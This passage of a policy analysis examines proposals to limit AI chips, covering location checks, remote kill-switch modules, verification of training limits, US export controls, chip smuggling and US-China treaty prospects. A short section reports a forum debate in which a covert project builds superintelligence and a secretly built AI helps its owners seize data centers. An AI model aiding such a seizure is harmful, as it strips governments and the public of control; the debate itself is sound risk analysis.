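Sending an inspector to every site is expensive, and two technical measures could replace some of the visits. One is location verification, which checks where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometers away. The think tank CNAS (2026) recommends location verification to stop scarce chips from reaching unauthorized users.

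The method fails if someone copies the key from the chip and uses it to answer from another machine. Current chips would also need new firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware, and owners could decline to install it. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling the location check with essential security updates. They expect this to work on individuals and small companies but not on a determined government, and they would use it only to supplement inspections.

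Remote authorization goes further, because a chip stops working unless someone outside keeps giving it permission. Vitalik Buterin (2025) describes such a system in *d/acc*, a post on technology policy. He would first make people legally liable for harm from AI. If he became convinced that stronger measures were needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical time.

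Manufacturers would build a trusted module into every industrial AI chip. Once a week, the module would need a digital signature from each of three major international bodies, at least one without military ties. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but any device can check. The same signatures would work for every chip in the world, so nobody could keep one company's chips running without authorizing everyone else's.

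Buterin considers it a major advantage that the signatures would be all-or-nothing, because this makes exemptions technically difficult. He expects governments to exempt their own armed forces from any ordinary safety rule, and he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. He would leave consumer devices out, and he expects people to resist any attempt to include them because weekly authorization would be a nuisance. The system would do little harm to developers until an emergency.

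Since all three signatures are necessary, any one of the bodies could stop the world's industrial AI hardware within a week by withholding its own. This makes a pause easy to start, but it also means that a hacker or a political dispute at a single body could start one that nobody else wanted.

A larger problem is that only new chips would have the module. Suppose every chip sold from the start of 2027 has one, sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year from 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and the 50 million older ones all keep working. Chips with the module would make up 62 percent of the world's AI compute after one year, 85 percent after two, and 94 percent after three. Switching them off could cut compute by 90 percent only in the third year, and would still leave as much running as existed at the end of 2026. To cut compute below that level, governments would have to find the old chips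 and shut them down or retrofit them, which requires a register like MIRI's.

A 99 percent cut would still leave 500,000 of 50 million H100-equivalents. A developer who controlled all of them could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about 20 days at 30 percent utilization. Under Buterin's design, the remaining chips would probably be more scattered, in consumer devices and in countries that refused to take part, which would make them much less useful for training.

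The module would also have to withstand attacks by governments with physical access to it. Scher and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that mechanisms this secure would take two to five years to develop, and they saw no significant progress in the year after it was published. Retrofitting old chips might then take another one to two years if governments were already tracking them. Buterin himself calls the idea a stopgap with holes in it. He expects a computation that needs a supercomputer today to run on a laptop in about five years.

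### What inspectors must learn to enforce a training limit

The most detailed account of verification comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND that draws on 18 interviews with experts. They consider rules on AI models, data and code, for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. To enforce such rules, inspectors would have to confirm that:

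- developers produced their models and outputs in the way they declared;
- the declared models, data and code comply with the rules;
- known data centers did no other large computations;
- nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips.

To enforce a limit on the number of chips, inspectors need to confirm only that there are no hidden chips. To enforce a limit on training, they also have to account for what known chips compute. They still have to search for hidden chips, because even perfect monitoring of known data centers would not reveal unknown ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster, explicitly leaves undeclared chips to other work.

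The designs combine these tasks differently:

| Rule | Count chips at factories | Find existing chips | Check what chips compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production limit | Yes | No | No |
| Buterin's switch | Yes, and test the module | Only to stop older chips | No |
| MIRI's treaty | Yes | Yes, in clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Yes |
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training pause | Useful for tracing chips | Yes | Yes |

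Checking what chips compute is hard because inspectors would have to examine a huge amount of secret data. A data center handles customers' private messages and its owner's most valuable code, and no company or government would give a foreign inspector a full copy of it.

One answer is to collect evidence and examine it separately. Devices called network taps record the data that passes between groups of chips. The operator keeps this data and gives the inspector only a hash of each piece, a short digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed the data. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that the inspector later picks some fingerprints at random and demands the matching data. The operator loads it into a sealed computer, which repeats the calculation and reports only whether the result agrees with the declaration. MIRI's *A system overview for near term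 low trust AI compute verification* follows the same pattern, using machines with no outside connection for the examination.

Inspectors would need to check only a small random sample of the records. If they check one in every 1,000, an operator who falsifies 5,000 records has a chance of 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent, of escaping notice. A forbidden training run would involve far more records than that. One the size of Grok 4 would produce more than 200 million, even if each record covered an hour of one chip's work. The calculation assumes that the taps miss nothing and that the sealed computer can recognize a false record. Both depend on hardware that engineers have not yet perfected.

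A cruder method is to slow the connections between chips so that they can answer questions but cannot train a large model. During training, groups of chips repeatedly send each other corrections to the model's parameters. A full set of corrections for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter, is a terabyte. Sending it over a connection limited to 10 megabytes per second takes about 28 hours, while sending a written answer of a few kilobytes takes less than a thousandth of a second.

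Slow connections would be a weaker barrier to training methods that exchange less data. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on decentralized training that could escape monitoring, partly to protect the verification system. A government that relied on slow connections might therefore also restrict some algorithm research, which supporters of chip limits hope to avoid.

Training thresholds also go out of date. Buterin gives the example of SB-1047, a California bill that would have applied to models costing more than $100 million to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a strong model, V3, for a reported $6 million. OpenAI's o1 and similar models moved part of the cost from training to inference, where a rule based on training cost does not count it. He argues that a hardware limit is more robust because compute has mattered in every recent generation of AI. A hardware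 limit would also become less effective if developers needed fewer chips for the same result, but it would still restrict both training and inference.

Inference may be harder to police than training. Scher and colleagues think inspectors can tell much more easily whether a developer is creating a new model than whether an existing model is doing dangerous work, such as research toward superintelligence. In 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for such work to be a serious concern. AI now does a growing share of the leading labs' research, so a training pause that ignores inference would cover less of the danger than it would have then. If inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, MIRI's treaty would require the owner to switch them off. An inspector can confirm that a chip is off without learning anything about its owner's software.

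### Which tools are ready

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify what large AI projects do. Three depend on people: programs that protect and reward whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence gathering. Governments could start all three with relatively little preparation, but the reliability of these methods is uncertain because a government that cheats can choose loyal staff and involve few people.

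The other three methods are technical. Security features inside a chip could log what it runs, network taps could record the traffic between chips, and sensors could measure physical signs such as power use. Baker and colleagues found plausible ways to overcome every obstacle they identified, but they expected that cheaters could defeat the technical methods until research had advanced substantially. Some of the security features already protect customers' data in commercial chips, but they would be less secure against a chip's owner or a supplier who wanted to deceive an inspector.

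Progress since that paper has been slow. Amodo Design, a hardware company that is building prototypes for Plan A, divided the network-tap approach into 17 engineering tasks and found that 6 had not been started and 7 were not on track, according to *Fides*, an open-source test system for the same approach. One unsolved task is to wipe a chip rack's memory and prove that nothing remains.

A network tap has to divert part of the light from the optical fiber that connects a data center's chips. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* leaves open whether the remaining signal would need amplification and whether factories could make enough fast, secure taps in time. It proposes starting with an inference-only demonstration on existing hardware. In the discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, one participant also recommends starting with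 inference and relying on audits of finished models until the methods for verifying training are ready. A training limit would therefore have to begin with weaker checks than a rule that allowed only approved models to run.

Power sensors are simpler, but small errors matter in a large data center. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project to test such equipment against deliberate attacks. Amodo ranks this kind of testing among the least developed parts of the field. Lucid, which has a commercial interest in verification, aims for an error of at most 10 percent when it infers an H100's computing from its power use. In a data center with a million H100-equivalents, a consistent 10 percent error could conceal the work of 100,000 chips, enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4 in a little over three months. Random errors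 would mostly cancel out over that time, but a cheating operator would try to make the errors consistent.

The tools for counting chips are more familiar than those for enforcing limits on training. Customs officers, auditors and nuclear inspectors already use seals, serial numbers, cameras and sales records. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place. Nobody has yet run such a system for AI chips, but it needs an organization and access more than new technology.

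### Whether chips are visible and software is not

Supporters of chip limits are right that chips are easier to observe than training runs. An inspector who arrives a month late can still count the chips in a building, but a finished training run leaves no trace in the hardware, so the inspector would need a reliable log or the finished model to detect it. Counting chips also reveals little about the owner's code or customers, so governments may accept it more readily.

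The difference in enforcement is smaller for the largest projects. A frontier training run occupies tens of thousands of chips for months, and hundreds of people may know about it. A whistleblower can report the run as easily as a hidden data center, and satellites can find the large clusters of chips it needs. A government that has located every large cluster knows everywhere a frontier run could happen.

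Chips are also harder for the public to track than their size suggests. Epoch AI estimates that in early 2025 its data on GPU clusters covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, with coverage of less than 4 percent for Google's TPUs and about 2 percent for the chips Nvidia designed for China. Governments can find out much more, because they can demand sales records and send inspectors. But those powers work best on companies that obey the law, and successful smuggling shows that buyers can obtain chips when no cooperative government is looking for them.

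Whether inspectors can find a cluster depends on its size and on who is hiding it. They can probably find a cluster of 10,000 chips almost anywhere. They might find a cluster of 100 if the local government helps, but would have little chance if that government owned it. The case that governments can enforce a chip limit is therefore strong for factories and very large data centers but weak for clusters near MIRI's threshold of 16.

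Enforcing a limit that covers old chips requires much of the same system as enforcing a training pause: registers, sales records, site visits, informants and the power to search suspicious buildings. It also carries the same risk of abuse. But if the limit only governs where chips are or how many there are, inspectors don't have to analyze code and data, where the technology is least ready. MIRI's treaty and Plan A lose that advantage because they let owners keep using large clusters under conditions that someone has to verify.

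A pure production limit avoids nearly all of this, since its inspectors can stay at the factories and their suppliers. But it would leave about 50 million H100-equivalents unregistered and free for any use. This stock would shrink as the chips aged. Scher and colleagues put the usual life cycle of an AI chip at only a few years, but that figure comes from a market in which owners can buy better replacements. If production stopped, owners would have good reason to repair their old chips and run them as long as possible.

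## What export controls on AI chips have shown

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These export controls are the largest test of restricting AI chips, but they differ from a worldwide limit. American officials want to slow China's progress in chips and AI and preserve the US lead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026).

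The controls hardly change the world's total supply of chips, so they provide little direct evidence about how fast AI would advance if the whole world had fewer. They show more about how chip designers, buyers and governments respond when a rule makes chips hard to get.

### How Nvidia designed chips to fit the rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, explains that the October 2022 rule required a license for a chip only if it had both a performance score of at least 4,800 and a connection to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. The formula for the score is essentially the same as the one in MIRI's treaty and gives the H100 a score of 15,840. In a public briefing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) added that American tools could no longer go to Chinese factories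 able to make logic chips with advanced transistors at 16 or 14 nanometers or below.

Because a chip had to meet both tests, Nvidia could avoid the rule by failing one. It slowed the connections to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The H800 kept the H100's computing speed, so its score was more than three times the threshold. SemiAnalysis found that the slower connections made almost no difference in real AI applications and that Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of the two chips to China. BIS came to believe that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

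BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023. According to the research firm Rhodium Group, any chip that scored 4,800 or more under the new thresholds needed a license, which BIS would normally refuse. A chip that scored at least 1,600 also needed a license if its performance density (its score divided by its die area in square millimeters) was 5.92 or more. Without the density test, a buyer could have combined many small, fast chips to replace one large one.

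Nvidia then designed the H20, a cut-down H100 with a score of about 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It does 15 percent as many calculations per second as the H100, but it has very fast memory, which the thresholds did not measure. Inference often depends more on how quickly a chip reads its memory than on how quickly it calculates, so the H20 was far more useful for running models than its score suggests.

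| Nvidia chip | Performance score | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | License required since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,840 | No license required until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | No license required until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,840 | Case-by-case licenses since January 2026 |

In September 2026, Nvidia released the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation chip that uses graphics memory instead of high-bandwidth memory. The Congressional Research Service thinks it may fall into a gray area of the export rules because buyers could also use it for large AI workloads. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent may have ordered as many as 3 million, though Nvidia can reportedly fill only about a tenth of the orders.

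### Withdrawn rules and approved sales

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to extend licensing to most of the world through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule. The rule exempted 18 close partners and kept the near-total refusal of licenses for China, Russia and North Korea. Most other countries would have faced caps on the total computing power each company could install there. Of all the export controls, these caps were the most like a worldwide limit, because they applied to friendly countries and counted total compute.

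The caps never took effect. Many governments in the middle group objected to being placed there, and some American companies lobbied against the rule. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026.

The policy on sales to China also changed. In April 2025, BIS began to require a license for Nvidia's H20 and at first refused to grant one. By August, President Trump had overturned that decision, on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. In December, he announced that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent. These revenue shares give the government a financial reason to approve more sales.

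In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case license review for chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples from every shipment. Total shipments of a product to China could not exceed half the amount shipped to customers in the United States, so the limit rises when those customers buy more.

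No H200 had reached a Chinese buyer under the new policy by late February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). BIS had reportedly approved sales to ten Chinese companies by May, but the Chinese government had set up its own approval system. In November, an estimated 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending its approval. If each counts as one H100-equivalent, they would add about 30 percent to the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025. The Congressional Research Service thinks Beijing uses these approvals to favor Chinese chips and to press Nvidia for better ones.

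### The rule on remote access and the bills in Congress

Until late 2026, the controls mainly covered where chips went, and Chinese companies could often rent the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule meant to stop them from getting around the controls this way.

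The rule took effect on November 19. An exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Data centers that work together as one system count as one. Data centers already over the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for chip exports to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the customer is based in the United States.

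A Chinese company might still rent several smaller groups of chips in unconnected data centers. These would work well enough for inference but poorly for a large training run.

Congress may write some of these controls into law. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three export control measures to the annual defense bill, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signaled support for a set of chip bills (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

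*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes a defense bill that would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and make businesses track their chips to combat smuggling. The bill also contains a softened version of the MATCH Act, which would press allied countries to sell China less chipmaking equipment. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. A senior House Republican released the bill's text on December 8, and the House had not yet voted on it.

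The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, is meant to track exported chips. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on every covered chip sent abroad, so that officials could tell whether someone had diverted it. The department could choose location checks, site inspections or another method. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows when inspectors will arrive can move the chips first, which is why nuclear inspectors come at short notice or at random. A limit on existing chips would need a similar tracking system that also covered chips inside the United States.

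### Smuggled chips and rented chips

CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 AI chips into China during 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, or about 3 percent of the AI chip capacity sold worldwide. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Epoch AI's covers all years up to that date and adjusts for chip performance.

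Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so analysts infer the total from trade records, court cases and press reports. For example, Malaysia's imports of Nvidia chips from Taiwan rose sharply in the first four months of 2025. Some of those chips may have gone on to China, and others into Malaysia's own new data centers. Members of Congress also noticed that Nvidia's sales in Singapore did not match demand there. In mid-2025, Nvidia reportedly began counting most of those sales as American, which made the records harder for outsiders to use.

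Smuggled chips are rarely found directly, and the finds are small. In October 2026, the Israeli security firm Lava reportedly found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which the rules ban from China, in the networks of the state-owned company China Telecom. A few finds like this confirm that smuggling happens, but they can't show whether the total is 100,000 chips or a million.

Chinese companies have also used large numbers of restricted chips outside China. Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, reportedly provided Blackwell chips worth $7.5 billion to sites in Southeast Asia that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could use. Nvidia says it stopped direct sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, but trade data reportedly show that its hardware kept reaching companies linked to Megaspeed afterward. US investigators have also looked into whether Megaspeed helped move chips into China.

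Existing controls did not necessarily forbid such rentals before November 2026. In September, Tencent reportedly signed a five-year lease for computing power at several of Oracle's data centers in Southeast Asia, where it planned to train models. Oracle canceled the deal two months later under pressure from the Trump administration. Better enforcement would not have stopped lawful rentals, so the rules themselves were part of the problem.

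### China's own chips

Huawei made only about 4 percent of the world's new AI chip capacity in 2025. The research firm TrendForce projects that Chinese companies will supply half of their country's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. That share can rise because Chinese factories make more chips or because the country imports fewer, and CSIS also describes official encouragement to avoid American chips unless they are absolutely necessary. A 50 percent share therefore doesn't mean that China can make as many chips as its companies want.

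Huawei has also relied on foreign factories. According to the Congressional Research Service, it used other design companies as intermediaries to have TSMC make Ascend chips despite the controls. High-bandwidth memory is another weak point. BIS restricted its sale to China in December 2024, and the Chinese government has reportedly pressed Washington to relax that rule. CXMT, which leads China's effort to make this memory, is not on the US list of restricted companies and can still buy some American equipment. Its share offering in Shanghai reportedly raised $8.6 billion in July 2026.

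The controls have not cut China's purchases of chipmaking equipment overall. Direct American exports to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $2.3 billion in 2025. But China's imports from all countries rose from $34.7 billion in 2022 to $50.4 billion in 2025, as Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore and others sold more. Some of this equipment may come from American companies' factories abroad. Much of the equipment is for making older kinds of chips, and China still can't buy EUV machines.

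Some advanced equipment has reached China illegally. In February 2026, the American manufacturer Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over 56 unlawful shipments to SMIC, China's leading chip foundry. The equipment, worth about $126 million, had gone through a subsidiary in South Korea.

The Asia Society, a research and cultural organization, argues that the restrictions have accelerated Chinese investment in chips and the search for workarounds. China had already adopted a policy in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls, to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030. The controls probably made that policy easier to carry out, because Chinese AI companies had less reason to buy Huawei's chips when they could freely buy Nvidia's. The government now requires companies that build or expand chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers.

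### A large gap in compute and a small gap in models

The United States has received about seven times as much of the AI compute sold since 2022 as China. At the end of 2025, five American AI developers together had roughly three times as much compute as all of China. The export controls explain some of this difference, but American companies have also spent far more on data centers. Some experts expect the gap to last until at least 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service.

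The gap between the countries' models is much smaller. Open models trail the best closed ones by three to fifteen months, and the strongest open models are Chinese.

DeepSeek drew wide attention to this small gap in January 2025 when it released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well on many tests as OpenAI's o1, which had been previewed only four months earlier. DeepSeek's efficient methods helped, but it had also trained the underlying model on H800s, chips that Nvidia could lawfully sell under the faulty 2022 thresholds. R1's success is therefore good evidence that the first rule was badly designed, but weaker evidence of what a Chinese lab could do without good chips. Many commentators nonetheless concluded that the export controls had failed.

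After Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released Kimi 3 in July 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused it of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and of using such chips in Thailand, probably for training. Moonshot may also have had access to about 20,000 H200s through a deal with Alibaba. At 30 percent utilization, that many H200s would need about sixteen months to repeat the Grok 4 training run. If the reports are right, Moonshot probably used other chips as well or trained Kimi 3 with much less compute than Grok 4 required.

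Chinese developers may also have saved compute through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies and officials accuse them of doing this to American models on a large scale. A lab that distills can stay only a few months behind the leader while using far fewer chips.

### Which lessons apply to a worldwide production limit

Smuggling and renting chips matter less under a worldwide production limit because they change who uses chips and where, without adding to the total. Smuggling would still be a serious problem for rules on existing chips, because smugglers could gather scattered chips for a covert project. Scarcity would also raise chip prices and smugglers' profits.

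Nvidia's redesigned chips show a weakness in any rule with a threshold. If a worldwide limit stopped production only of chips above a certain score, designers would again sell chips just below it. A cap on the combined performance of all new AI chips would be harder to avoid, because weaker chips would still count toward it. But regulators would have to keep updating the formula for measuring performance. BIS took a year to correct its first formula, and the second still didn't account for the H20's fast memory.

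When companies complained that the 2022 controls had come too suddenly, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. If a worldwide limit were announced in advance, every AI developer would have the same reason to stockpile. At the rate projected for 2026, chipmakers would sell about 16 million H100-equivalents in six months, nearly as many as they had sold in total by the end of 2025. Governments would have to impose the limit with little notice or accept that developers would have many more chips when it took effect.

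The small gap between Chinese and American models is a poor guide to what a worldwide limit would do. Chinese developers can study, and perhaps distill, models that American companies trained with far more compute. Under a worldwide limit, the leaders would also be short of new chips and would have no one ahead of them to copy.

A worldwide limit may strengthen the incentive to build a separate supply chain. Export controls already leave Huawei with fewer foreign competitors at home. If China stayed out of the limit, Huawei could also sell to foreign buyers whose usual suppliers had stopped production. If China joined, its government might still want factories and equipment in reserve in case the agreement ended. China's rising imports of chipmaking equipment show that the limit would have to bind Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States.

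At its 2025 production rate, Huawei would need about 25 years to make as much AI chip capacity as the world bought in 2025. If it could double its output every year, it would reach that amount in the fifth year.

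## Whether governments would agree to limit chips

A chip limit could begin with the United States and its allies, with an agreement between the United States and China, or with a worldwide treaty. Including more governments would close gaps in the limit but make it more likely that at least one would refuse.

### The United States and its allies alone

The United States and its allies lead in every step of making an AI chip. China has a weaker version of most of them.

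| Production step | Main suppliers outside China | China's own capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon (United States) | Huawei |
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | None |
| Other factory equipment | United States, Japan, Netherlands | Domestic makers, plus large imports |
| Logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT, still developing it |

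Each step of AI chip production depends on the others, so a single government could stop most of it. If Taiwan ordered TSMC to stop making AI logic dies, South Korean memory makers would have few AI chips to supply. A government that refused to join could do much less to keep production going. ASML could keep selling machines, but another company would need years to replace TSMC's output using them. In the short run, a limit outside China therefore needs very few governments to agree.

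The few countries that make advanced chips would give up some of their most valuable exports. Many governments friendly to the United States objected even to the Diffusion Rule's caps on computing power, and a halt in production would be a far greater sacrifice for Taiwan and South Korea.

China would gain from a limit it had not joined, but not immediately. Suppose the allies stop production at the end of 2026, with about 50 million H100-equivalents in the world. If each country's share of these matches its share of all compute sold since 2022, the United States has about 36 million and China about 5 million. At its 2025 output, Huawei would need nearly 60 years to make up the difference. If Huawei doubled its output every year from 2025, China would catch up around the end of 2030. It would catch up sooner as chips wore out, because American owners could not replace theirs.

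Doubling every year would be hard without EUV machines, and harder if the allies also stopped selling China other chipmaking equipment. A halt by the allies alone would therefore probably leave the United States ahead for several years, but the US government would be choosing to shrink its own lead.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, recommend that Washington deny chips and equipment to China while American companies build as fast as they can. Michaela Dodge works at a US defense think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded chip companies. They cite estimates that the allies' control of key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years. Current US policy is much closer to their position than to a limit on American chips, although H200 sales to China depart from it.

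### An agreement between the United States and China

An agreement between the United States and China would cover Huawei as well as Nvidia. Either government could refuse, and even if both agreed, the United States would need help from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to carry out its side.

One reason China might agree to limit chips is that it is behind the United States in AI. In Plan A, the United States has a large lead in both models and compute by 2029, and China's leaders fear that the gap will keep growing. The AI Futures Project argues that the side that is falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal. Dodge and Hochberg agree that China wants arms control for AI, partly because slowing everyone else would help it catch up.

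They draw the opposite conclusion because they expect Beijing to cheat. In their view, American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party could decide which rules to apply at home. They compare the cheating they expect with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record on arms control.

Dodge and Hochberg argue that inspectors can't count AI the way they count missiles, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign. This is a good objection to limits on what AI does, but a weaker one to limits on chips, which inspectors can count. They also doubt that governments could enforce a ceiling on computing. But their own plan calls for strict controls on chips, including those already in use abroad, which would require governments to keep track of them.

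Whatever makes a freeze more attractive to the United States tends to make it less attractive to China, and vice versa. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up the American lead in AI. If China caught up, the United States would have more reason to sign and China would have less. Both would want a freeze at the same time only if each feared advanced AI, or the race to build it, more than it valued the chance of winning.

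China may also not feel that it is losing. A critic of Plan A, writing on LessWrong, estimated the American lead in models at about eight months and noted that China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and many other technologies. The critic doubted that China, as a rising and confident power, would decide within a few years that it needed one of the most invasive deals in history. The AI Futures Project accepted that its argument would be much weaker if China caught up or did not realize that a few months' gap could be fatal.

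Even a Chinese government worried about AI might distrust a freeze, because stopping production today would lock in the American lead in compute. Beijing also wants its own chip industry, and a government that apparently delays H200 imports to favor Chinese chips is unlikely to close Huawei's production lines without a large concession. The obvious concession is a bigger share of future chips, but that would end the United States' lead.

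Plan A gives countries another reason to distrust each other, because it relies on each being able to destroy the other's AI chips. The same critic warned that a country whose economy depended less on AI might gain by destroying everyone's chips, and that an unstable leader might do it for reasons unrelated to AI. Experts would also probably disagree about whether a rival's AI research had become dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch.

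A production limit doesn't need this arrangement, because neither country has to leave its data centers exposed to the other. It would also leave less to argue about later. In one of Plan A's imagined disputes, over AI that keeps learning while people use it, the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree to a ban. If chip production stopped completely, the main question left would be when to restart it. A yearly quota would cause more disputes than a complete halt, because the two countries would have to divide it and agree on how to measure each new chip.

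### The argument over covert projects

Each government would also have to consider whether the other was hiding chips. In July 2026, people discussing Plan A on LessWrong disagreed about how much a covert project could gain. One commenter had asked why governments willing to adopt Plan A could not instead dismantle the compute supply chain by destroying factories, EUV machines and a large share of existing chips.

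Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, answered that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but it would make hidden chips more valuable. Under Plan A, a covert project with 100,000 chips would have little strategic advantage because everyone else would have enormous data centers. Even in a world with 50 million H100-equivalents, it would have only 0.2 percent of the total. If governments had destroyed most other chips, the same project might have the largest cluster in the world.

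He imagined a scenario in 2040 in which negotiations over restarting AI have stalled and a covert project has spent ten years making its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient. The project is a few years from automating AI research, and could build superintelligence a few years after that.

The commenter who replied was less worried, for several reasons:

- Governments frightened enough to blow up their own EUV machines would probably not want to build dangerous AI in secret, and few others could hide 100,000 chips.
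- Spies would have a better than 70 percent chance of finding the project, and other countries would then very likely bomb it.
- Most of the chips would probably break after about five years, and the project could not buy new ones.
- A successful project would still need robots, factories and more chips to gain power over other countries, and these would be conspicuous in a world without advanced computing.

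The commenter added that Plan A could be more vulnerable to a covert project. A secretly built AI could help its owners seize part of the huge data centers and robot industry that Plan A allows, whereas a world that had dismantled its chips would have much less to seize.

Another participant objected that fear of AI doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. Two frightened governments would agree on a stricter limit, but each could still gain power by secretly going a little beyond it. The answer was that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when they could gain by cheating.

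The 70 percent estimate is a guess, but it helps show what deterrence requires. If a project has a 30 percent chance of staying hidden, a government that weighs only expected gains and losses would try it if success were worth more than about 2.3 times the harm from punishment. A government that expected AI to give it lasting military dominance might take that risk, but one that expected to lose control of the AI would not want to build it at all.

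The threat of bombing is also most credible against a weak country. The United States and China are best able to hide 100,000 chips, and both have nuclear weapons, so either might hesitate to attack the other. But Scher and colleagues consider a cluster of that size easy to find. A secret project would probably have to split up its chips, which would slow its training. It would probably also have to store spares before the factories closed.

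Kokotajlo did not think the answer was obvious either way. His argument applies most strongly to the most severe limits. A cap on new production would leave other countries with millions of chips, so a covert project would have only a small share. Governments that destroyed most existing chips would need to be much more confident that they could find the rest.

### A worldwide agreement

Most countries make no AI chips, so they could not undermine a production limit by refusing to sign it. They matter more for rules on existing chips, because a country outside the agreement could keep inspectors out of its data centers. Countries other than the United States and China have about 18 percent of the compute sold since 2022. By the end of 2026, their share could be about 9 million H100-equivalents, more than the five leading American labs had together a year earlier.

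A freeze would leave many of these countries with almost no chips. They might benefit from safer AI, but governments with little computing power are asking for more. On November 23, 2026, a special summit on AI safety in Barbados ended with a call for governments, businesses and philanthropies to set up shared regional pools of GPUs, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. A production cap could reserve some new chips for these pools, whereas a complete halt would mean taking chips from someone else's data centers.

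At the same summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent, credible oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that AI makers must be accountable, as in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

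In these reported remarks, Guterres asked for common ways to evaluate and verify risks, but not for limits on chips. Governments could later use the institutions that do this to monitor hardware. They would first have to reconcile a chip limit with the summit's demand for wider access to chips.

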